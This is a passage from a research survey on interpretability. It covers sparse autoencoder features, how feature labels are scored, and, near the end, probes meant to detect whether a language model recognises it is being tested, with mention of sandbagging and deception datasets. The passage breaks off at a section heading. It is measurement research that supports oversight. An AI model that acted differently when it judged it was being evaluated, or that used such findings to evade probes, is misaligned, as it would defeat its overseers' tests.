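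Features also fire for concepts that the model has inferred. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features that respond most strongly to that word became active. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers inhibited those features, it suggested decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem instead.

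The gallbladder features had been active from the start, alongside the preeclampsia ones. In another case, a woman had a sudden severe headache, and features for symptoms of meningitis fired even though meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. The model may have been considering meningitis, as a doctor might before ruling it out, or it may have concluded that the patient had it. Only the second would be a mistake, and we can't tell from the firing alone which happened.

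### The feature prepares an output

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it writes one token at a time, often starts looking for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them.

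The first line mentions a carrot, so the "rabbit" feature might have fired just because carrots and rabbits go together. The interventions make it unlikely that this is the only reason. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words in the middle of the line so that it could end on "habit". Suppressing both candidates and activating a "green" feature affected the final word only when done at the line break, not at the other tokens tested.

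In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line they list as a success ends in "hare", so the feature may carry something about the animal as well as the word. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some of the features.

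The "green" feature also fires when the model reads the word "green", even misspelled. Someone who named it after its strongest activating examples would call it a feature for the word "green" and wrongly count its firing on a line break as an error. On the line break, the model is considering "green" as a word to write later, and the feature can fire correctly even if the word never appears. In the first poem, for example, the "habit" feature fired correctly because "habit" was a real candidate, although the model chose "rabbit".

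A plan can still be bad, for instance if the planned word doesn't rhyme. That is a different failure from mistaking one thing for another, and researchers would have to judge the plan by what the model goes on to write.

### Features share dimensions

Some firings have no connection with the concept at all. Models can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. Shi and colleagues write the activation as a sum:

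h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction for one concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Reading along one direction also picks up part of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it. Researchers call this effect interference.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to represent three concepts. Red things have the direction (1, 0), Tuesdays have (0, 1), and cricket has (0.6, 0.8). All three directions have length 1.

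| Text | h | Reading along "red" |
|---|---|---|
| A fire engine, red at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| A cricket match, with nothing red | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| A faded brick, red at strength 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The cricket match scores higher for red than the brick does, so any threshold low enough to catch the brick also fires on cricket. A better reading method would look at both numbers together. It could explain (0.6, 0.8) as cricket alone, or as red at 0.6 combined with Tuesdays at 0.8. If few concepts are usually present at once, cricket alone is the better explanation. Sparse methods rely on this preference for fewer concepts. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout that recovers every combination of active concepts needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A sparse method can use a layer whose width grows roughly in proportion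 to that number.

Real overlaps are usually much smaller than 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 unrelated concepts are present at strength 1, their effects partly cancel and typically add up to about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. In texts with nothing red, the reading along "red" would then be above zero about half the time but above 0.31 only about 2% of the time. The directions in a trained model aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they explain why an encoder needs a cut-off above zero and why interference should mostly produce weak firings.

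The best evidence for interference comes from toy models, where researchers know every direction because they chose the concepts themselves. They don't have a full list of the concepts in a large model, so it is hard to prove that a particular weak firing is interference and not a faint response to something relevant.

If these weak values don't affect later layers, the model has made no error and the researcher has read noise. If interference is strong enough to change the output, the model does make an error. That error occurs because the directions for "cricket" and "red" happen to overlap, whereas a person mistakes an orange sock for a red one because the colors look alike.

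### Researchers switched the feature on

In 2024 Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its usual maximum. The model's normal answer to a question about its physical form was that it was an AI and didn't have one. Beckmann and Queloz recount that with the feature fixed at that level, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge.

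In this kind of steering, researchers set the feature's activation directly, bypassing the input, so the firing was not an error in detecting a bridge. Pressing on someone's eye can similarly make them see a flash of light. The statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" was false, but later layers produced it from the activation researchers had imposed.

An implanted activation can also mislead a model about what it meant to say. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's answer at a point where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations, including the injected one, to judge whether it had meant to say "bread".

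Models can sometimes detect changes made to their activations. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject thoughts into their activations and asked whether they detected any. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

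Models may be worse at naming an injected thought than at detecting one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. This fits a result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When the researchers began a Claude model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought, but hadn't injected one, the model's most likely guess was "elephant".

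### A familiar name and an invented answer

Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, it guesses freely. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model answered "pickleball". Michael Batkin isn't a known athlete, but a sport is a reasonable completion. When they asked the same model about him in a chat, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Anthropic had fine-tuned it to avoid inventing answers.

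The researchers traced this restraint to features they labelled "can't answer". Features that fire on almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen that activation. When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

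Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led it to give a reply that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The features misfired when the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active again, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited these "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model declined to answer.

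For comparison, they asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their own team. None of the "known answer" features was active, and the model said it couldn't name one with confidence. When they activated the features, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew as they increased the strength.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the circuit fits together. Let the default be 5, so that

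can't answer = 5 + unfamiliar name − known answer

with negative results set to zero, and let the model decline whenever the result is above 2.

| Prompt | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | Can't answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 3 | 0 | 8 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 0 | 8 | 0 | Basketball |
| Karpathy's paper | 0 | 4 | 1 | Names the wrong paper |
| Karpathy's paper, "known answer" inhibited | 1 | 1 | 5 | Declines |
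| Batkin's sport, "known answer" activated | 0 | 7 | 0 | Names a random sport |

The "known answer" features are the clearest candidate here for a capacity that a model used without fulfilling its function. They were active for Jordan and inactive for Batson, which is some evidence of a capacity to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't. There is also good reason to think this is their function, because fine-tuning discouraged invented answers, and suppressing "can't answer" helps with that only if the model knows the answer. With Karpathy, on an ordinary prompt, the features acted as they do for Jordan even though the model didn't know the answer. Correcting them also improved the response, which is evidence of misrepresentation under Harding's test.

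This case is also easier to check than most, because whether a model knows an answer is a fact about the model. Researchers can ask the question in several ways, without having to decide whether a text describes something red or whether someone is running a test.

The features may instead detect familiar names. If so, they fired correctly for Karpathy, and the error lies in the connection that lets a familiar name lead to an answer. This is a serious alternative, especially for the "known entity" features, since the model did recognise Karpathy. To test it, researchers could ask many questions about famous people that the model can't answer, and others about obscure people that it can. If the "known answer" features follow the fame of the name in both sets, they are mislabelled, like CLIP's spider neuron. If they mostly follow whether the model can answer, they misfired on Karpathy.

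The model might also have stored one of Karpathy's papers and answered wrongly because it failed to retrieve it. In that case, the label "known answer" was accurate in a sense. Asking the model to pick his papers from a list would help rule this out.

Researchers only partly understand the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found its features with a replacement model, a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, and then tested them in the original. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features on a prompt about Michael Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The evidence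 that "known answer" features contributed to the Karpathy error is good, but it comes from one natural error and a few comparison prompts.

### Whose emotion does an emotion feature mark?

In 2026 Anthropic reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), an independent assessment, explains that these representations vary with how positive or negative the conversation is and influence what the model writes. Anthropic concluded that the model has "functional emotions" but did not claim that it feels them.

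If a "desperation" feature fires, the desperation could be in the text, in a character the model is playing, or in the model's own processing. Suppose a user cheerfully shares a cleaning tip that involves mixing bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. If a "fear" feature fires, it doesn't match the user's mood or the tone of the text. It might match the Assistant, the character that developers train a chat model to play, because a helpful assistant should be alarmed. In a passage about a terrified sailor, the fear is in the text, and the Assistant has no reason to be afraid.

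There is some evidence that chat models represent the Assistant's reactions as well as the emotions in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a chat model with the same model before fine-tuning, using a lens that finds words a model is disposed to say. In the fine-tuned model, reactions such as empathy and concern about safety appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. In tests of its behaviour, "panic" sometimes appeared in the lens when the model's output didn't express it. But the model could have been disposed to say "panic" because it was thinking about panic, without reacting that way itself.

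A feature firing is not enough to support the third reading. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* compares the findings with emotions in animals and people, which reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Claude's representations change its output without this kind of reorganisation. The paper also counts the consistency of Claude's representations as a mismatch, because human emotions have variable patterns in the brain.

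The first objection is stronger than the second. A method that looks for features that systematically encode an emotion will tend to find consistent ones, whatever else the model contains. The first objection still needs adjusting for a transformer, which passes every token through the same number of layers, so a faster or slower decision could only appear in how much the model writes before it commits to something. Still, the findings support the claim that the model represents emotions in a conversation, and give some support to the claim that it represents the Assistant's emotions. They don't establish that the model's own processing involves an emotion, so researchers should specify whose desperation a label like "desperation" refers to before they count its errors.

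### How to tell the causes apart

Existing diagnostic schemes don't cover all of these causes. Kim and colleagues sort features into five groups. The first contains features with good descriptions. In two more, the description misses either a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a shared context, such as topic or tone. The last two contain defective features, which either fire on unrelated examples or split one concept with another feature at an arbitrary boundary. None of the groups covers a sound feature that has an accurate label but sometimes fires when it shouldn't. The scheme would attribute those misfires to a bad description or a defective feature.

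Suppose a feature labelled "rabbit" fires on a passage with no rabbits in it. Each cause predicts a different observation:

- If the label is too narrow, the unexpected inputs have something in common, such as hares and hutches. A wider label predicts new firings correctly, and the feature has the same effect on the model's output for hares as for rabbits.
- If the model is thinking about rabbits, the firing depends on the instructions, the question or an inference from the passage. Keeping the passage and changing the question can make it disappear.
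- If the feature is preparing an output, suppressing it at that token changes a word that the model writes later.
- If the cause is interference, the firing is usually weak and the inputs share nothing relevant. Removing the other active concepts whose directions overlap with "rabbit" lowers the reading by the amount that the overlap predicts.
- If researchers switched the feature on, it returns to normal when they stop intervening.
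- If the feature has misfired, something in the passage makes the model treat it as being about a rabbit. Turning the feature down improves the model's answer.

The hardest causes to tell apart are a narrow label and a misfire. If a feature labeled "rabbits" fires on hares, the label may be too narrow for a feature that covers both animals, or the feature may be a rabbit feature that misfires on hares. Both kinds of feature can fire on exactly the same passages. The label is too narrow if the firings on hares help the model's predictions, which researchers can check by turning the feature down on many such passages.

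## How are feature labels tested on inputs that lack the target?

To judge whether "rabbit" is a good label for a feature, researchers need to know how often the feature fires on inputs without a rabbit and how often it fails to fire on inputs with one. One firing on a passage about hares doesn't establish either rate. Measuring them requires inputs that someone has labelled without looking at the feature.

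### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a feature fires on 95% of inputs with the target and on 1% of inputs without it, and the target occurs once in every 1,000 inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, the counts are:

| | Target present | Target absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Feature is silent | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

The usual measures of error all come from this table:

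- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of inputs with the target on which the feature fires: 95/100, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of inputs without the target on which it stays silent: 98,901/99,900, or 99%. The other 1% is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of firings that have the target: 95/1,094, or 8.7%.
- AUROC, the usual measure for probes, is the average of sensitivity and specificity if we record only whether the feature fired. Here it is 0.97.

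An AUROC of 0.97 is therefore compatible with more than nine in ten firings being off-target. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same when the target becomes rarer, but precision falls. With s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and p for the share of inputs that have the target,

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The same feature has a precision of 99% when half the inputs contain the target, 49% when one in 100 does, and 8.7% when one in 1,000 does. A researcher who tested the feature on a balanced dataset could not tell from that test that most of its firings in ordinary use will be on inputs without the target.

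A neuron's false positive rate, the share of inputs without the target that activate it, can be much lower than the share of its activations that are wrong. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured the false positive rate for 64 labelled neurons in an image classifier and called it the label's error margin. For a neuron labelled "buffet", 12.4% of images without a buffet produced more than a fifth of its maximum activation. They concluded that when the neuron fires this strongly, it is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the share of wrong activations also depends on how common buffets are. If one image in 100 shows a buffet, then 10,000 images contain 9,900 without one, and about 1,225 of those will activate the neuron this strongly. At most 84 of the 100 images with a buffet will do so, since the neuron responds to only 83.6%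 of them at any strength. About 94% of the neuron's activations at this strength would then be wrong.

The margins also varied with the images. On a second dataset, 25.8% of the images without a buffet passed the same cut-off, about twice the margin. But Dalal and colleagues found significantly lower rates in the second dataset for 13 to 23 of the 33 labels they tested, depending on the cut-off.

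### What the strongest activations hide

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can be very different from those that usually activate it. For example, 85% of the earlier "red" feature's firings are on passages about debt. If the feature responds more strongly to red things, the top 20 examples will all describe red things, and whoever writes the label will never see a passage about debt.

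Dalal and colleagues measured a pattern of this kind. One neuron responded to 95.5% of images of a central reservation, the strip that divides the two sides of a road. It also responded to many images without one:

| Activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum | Images without a central reservation that reach it |
|---|---|
| Above 0% | 85.0% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% |
| Above 40% | 19.7% |
| Above 60% | 2.9% |

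The label fits better as the cut-off rises. At the lowest cut-off, the neuron barely distinguishes roads with a central reservation from everything else.

Searching for extreme responses can be even more misleading when researchers construct the inputs. In image networks, they often run an optimiser to create the picture that activates a unit most strongly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered a network so that this procedure produced arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. They also found that unaltered networks process optimised pictures and natural images along largely different paths. Language researchers mostly use real text, which makes the problem milder, but sorting that text by activation strength still selects unusual cases.

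Looking at strong activations is defensible because a label that fits only those could still describe most of what the feature contributes. An activation of 10 contributes ten times as much to a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction as an activation of 1, and many weak activations may be interference, as in the earlier example of the cricket match. But such a label is a poor guide for a monitor that counts every value above zero.

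### Scoring a description

To test a description, a language model called the scorer reads it with some new texts and predicts which of them activate the feature. Kim and colleagues use two scores of this kind and a third that doesn't need a scorer. The detection score measures whether the scorer can pick out the passages that activate the feature, and the fuzz score measures whether it can tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the description and the texts. On all three scales, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

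If the texts that don't activate a feature are chosen at random, the test can miss both low sensitivity and an overly broad description. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Suppose 1,000 passages in a million describe a rabbit, and a feature fires on 100 of them and on nothing else, so its sensitivity is only 10%. All 50 activating texts will describe rabbits, and the 50 random texts probably won't, so a scorer given the description "rabbits" will classify every text correctly. The description "animals" would score almost as well, because few random texts mention an animal.

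*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a measure used alone can favour the wrong label. In its example, a neuron fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives the paper's results with the names "precision" and "recall" swapped, because it treats the firing as a detection of the labelled thing, whereas the paper treats the label as a prediction of the firing.

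| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of inputs where the labelled thing is present and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It can separate the label "pet" from both "animal" and "dog", whereas precision can't separate it from "animal" and sensitivity can't separate it from "dog".

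Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the measures themselves. They took a correct set of concept labels and either deleted half of them at random, which makes the concept too specific, or added extra labels, which makes it too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUROC failed, as did the common method of scoring features on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

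When the target is rare, AUROC can stay high even if half of a feature's firings count as false positives. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 100 inputs in 100,000 that have the target. If someone deletes half of the target labels, 50 correct firings now count as false positives, but they are only 50 of 99,950 negatives. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.99975, while precision and overlap both fall to 0.5.

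Noisy features, which fire on examples with nothing in common, can also get high scores. Kim and colleagues assigned a reference category to each of 233 features that experts had examined by hand. Thresholds on the scores alone classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained. One of the researchers chose the reference categories with help from a language model, so they are careful judgments rather than ground truth.

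The three experts in that study each gave a final category by hand to only about 100 of 16,384 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. This put the share of well-explained features at 45% to 51%, depending on the expert. Against the reference categories, the experts' own labels had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set has unusually many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better elsewhere, but 45% to 51% is still a rough estimate.

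### Harder tests for a label

The first remedy is to sample across the whole range of activation. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and took five from each. If a "red" feature responds weakly to debt, whoever writes the description should now see some passages about debt.

Researchers should then test the description on texts that were not used to write it. Lamsiyah and colleagues count correctly predicting unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they want counterexamples, hard negatives, and a demonstration that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A hard negative, or near miss, is an input that lacks the target but resembles inputs that have it.

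Reasoning models often write "wait" when they backtrack, meaning that they abandon one approach and try another, so a feature labelled "backtracking" may respond only to the word. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful pair of sentences for checking this. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait" but no backtracking, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without using the word. A feature that fires on the first and not the second is probably responding to "wait".

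Wang and colleagues removed such cues from texts that did backtrack. Features from two ordinary sparse autoencoders, which encode one token at a time, then detected under 5% of the cases. An autoencoder that encodes the average activation over a longer stretch of text detected 66%. Testing the ordinary features only on typical examples of backtracking would not have revealed this weakness.

Their score for descriptions also avoids rewarding vague ones. Let r₊ be the share of active texts that a description matches, and r₋ the share of inactive texts that it correctly excludes. The score for one feature is

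2·r₊·r₋ / (r₊ + r₋)

A description as vague as "text" matches every active text but excludes nothing, so it scores zero. A plain average of r₊ and r₋ would give it 0.5.

Counterexamples can also improve a description. For the "red" feature, the process might go like this:

1. The first description is "red things". It correctly predicts firings on strawberries and fire engines.
2. A researcher tries "The firm has been in the red since March". The feature fires, so the new description is "red things or the word 'red'".
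3. She tries "They parked the crimson van outside". The feature stays silent, so she shortens the description to "the word 'red'".
4. She tries a passage about a ripe strawberry that never uses the word. If the feature stays silent again, the description survives. If it fires, she needs a more complicated one.
5. She scores the final description on fresh texts, because she has fitted it to the earlier ones.

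People who check descriptions can be swayed by them. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the suggested description "missing" before looking at a feature's examples. The expert rejected it after finding few matches, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first idea one encounters. The two experts who looked at the examples first didn't show this pattern.

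### Silence where the target is present

You can't tell what a feature misses by looking only at texts that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for misses without using a written description of the feature. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts and had it write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

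Tian and colleagues applied the method to an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested did well. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The true numbers could be higher, because the team sampled 10,000 features and kept only 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely or failed on shortened versions of their own examples. They note that this may favour simpler features.

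The generated texts might have been bad imitations, so human judges compared them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) ran a related test in which they paraphrased texts and checked whether each active feature stayed active. They used Top-k autoencoders on GPT-2, an old and small model. Features that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs stayed active 64.5% of the time when the autoencoder kept 32 features per token, but only 49.7% when it kept 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so tuning the autoencoder for reconstruction accuracy would have made these rarer features less reliable under paraphrase.

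Their explanation is that rare features often score only just above the cut-off for the k strongest, so other features can overtake them when a change of wording shifts many scores slightly. Active features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6%. Huang and colleagues point out that not every dropout is a failure. For example, a feature for the word "rabbit" should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces "rabbit" with "bunny".

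Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified, can also cause a sparse autoencoder's feature to stay inactive on inputs that contain its concept. It occurs when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. Suppose a model represents mathematics with the direction m and algebra with the direction a, both of length 1 and at right angles. A passage about geometry has the activation m, and a passage about algebra has m + a.

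An autoencoder with separate features for the mathematics direction m and the algebra direction a would reconstruct the algebra passage with both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the algebra feature instead had the combined direction (m + a)/√2, it could reconstruct the passage equally well on its own at strength 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the second solution. The "mathematics" feature then fires on geometry but not on algebra. All its activating examples are about mathematics, so they don't show that the feature misses algebra.

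One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a real pair like this. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second fired only on "state". Both features had accurate descriptions, and the expert could see the split only by reading their examples side by side. The three experts' final totals for such splits ranged from 18 to 57 features out of 16,384, although their tool only showed pairs with fairly similar directions.

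Because of absorption, an inactive feature doesn't establish that its concept is absent. When the "mathematics" feature is inactive on algebra, the direction m is still present in the activation and a linear probe could read it, but the algebra feature now includes it.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

All these tests depend on the autoencoder having found something in the model worth labelling. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders do this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 features and the correct number active for each activation.

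In the more realistic version, where some directions occur far more often than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, a Top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common. But Top-k autoencoders can be sensitive to the choice of k. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment, by Chen and colleagues, in which recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

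Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used single features to predict a concept. In a test of editing facts by changing features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

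Directions kept "close to random" could still change more than the phrase suggests. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to learn a good deal in a space of thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions hardly overlap. Versions with completely fixed directions did worse on several measures. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder, which determines what makes each feature fire, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. They present the results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That reading is fair, because we can't use a measure to validate either kind of autoencoder if it barely separates the two.

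Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues randomised the language model's weights instead. In several settings, autoencoders trained on the activations of these random transformers had aggregate interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. Even a random transformer gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "rabbit" and a scorer can describe it correctly. That description would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

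Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a more realistic artificial test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, as algebra falls under mathematics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each learned feature to the known feature it fits best, then compute its precision and recall as a detector of that feature. None of the five types of autoencoder they trained was perfect, and the type that detected known features best reconstructed activations comparatively poorly. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because its artificial activations satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by design. An autoencoder that fails the test is unlikely to succeed on a real model, but one that passes could still fail if the real model represents some concepts differently.

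### Chance discoveries

A researcher who looks through 32,000 features for one that tracks sentiment will find many that seem to, some of them by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries. He took the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method has three steps:

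1. Generate a fake copy of each feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but the procedure never uses the sentiment labels.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the originals and copies together. For each feature, compute W, the size of the original's weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
3. Choose the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

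The third step works because a feature with no information about sentiment is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of features that score well below their copies therefore estimates how many of those that score well above did so by chance. Enkhbayar kept 129 features with a threshold of 0.158, which means that at most 11 features fell below −0.158.

The guarantee that, on average, at most about 10% of the discoveries are false depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, but autoencoder features are often exactly zero. He also concludes that about 75% of the features he examined carry no relevant signal. That doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold when its signal is weak or when another feature carries the same information.

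Knockoffs also don't test whether a feature's label is correct. A feature that fires on the word "boring" could easily pass a knockoff test because the word predicts bad reviews, but "negative sentiment" would still be the wrong label for it.

### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

A low score can mean either that the feature is erratic or that its description is poor. Tian and colleagues left descriptions out of their method for this reason. In early trials, they also showed the language model an automatically generated description of the feature, and the texts it wrote were then less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that some descriptions were too general, in which case those descriptions caused the extra failures to activate the feature.

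The problem partly remains when the description is left out, because the language model still has to infer what the examples have in common. Suppose it is given "station", "static" and "Stanford" and writes a sentence containing "state". If the feature doesn't activate, that counts as a miss, but it would be correct under the label "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". The second label will always score better on error rates, just as "red things or debt" scored better than "red things" on mutual information.

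The clumsier label is better for a monitor because it predicts exactly when the feature will fire. Whether the feature has failed to detect "state" depends on the feature's function, which error rates can't show. If later layers respond to "state" through the second feature the same way they respond to "station" through the first, the two features serve one function, and the first feature's gap comes from the autoencoder rather than from an error by the model.

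## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect that a model is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, which researchers call deployment. The usual internal evidence for it is a probe that separates benchmark prompts from prompts that real users wrote. The two kinds of prompt also differ in layout, subject and style, so the probe could be responding to those differences instead of to whether the model is being tested. Many researchers nonetheless take such a probe to show that the model can detect when it is being tested.

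Researchers turned to activations because what models say is an unreliable guide to whether they recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's figures for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore suggest that awareness had fallen. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* points out that asking is also flawed, because a question about testing is itself a sign of a test.

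### What the probes separate

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* computed a direction for each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from each of six training sets. The set that generalised best consists of simple pairs in which a user asks whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, the researchers project every token's activation onto this direction and take the mean.

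At the best layer for each training set, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829 on questions labelled as tests or deployment. The probe trained on the simple pairs reached 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. These baselines rule out some crude shortcuts, but none measures whether a prompt is laid out like a benchmark question. The researchers also chose the layers by their scores on the same questions, which inflates the scores somewhat.

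They then ran the probe on four datasets for studying deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94.2% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing ones and 37% of a set of short, lifelike situations. It also gave test-like scores to some requests from real users, such as one to find the three least common values in a list of numbers. The researchers noticed that these requests resembled benchmark maths questions.

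*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 prompt pairs that set the same task with different framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The paper says surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe because each pair is matched in style and content. But it tested the probe on an honesty benchmark and on real conversations, which differ from each other in topic, style and length. A direction learned from the word "evaluator" may also respond to text that usually appears near that word. The probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation at any layer was no stronger than a random direction's.

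### Crossing context with format

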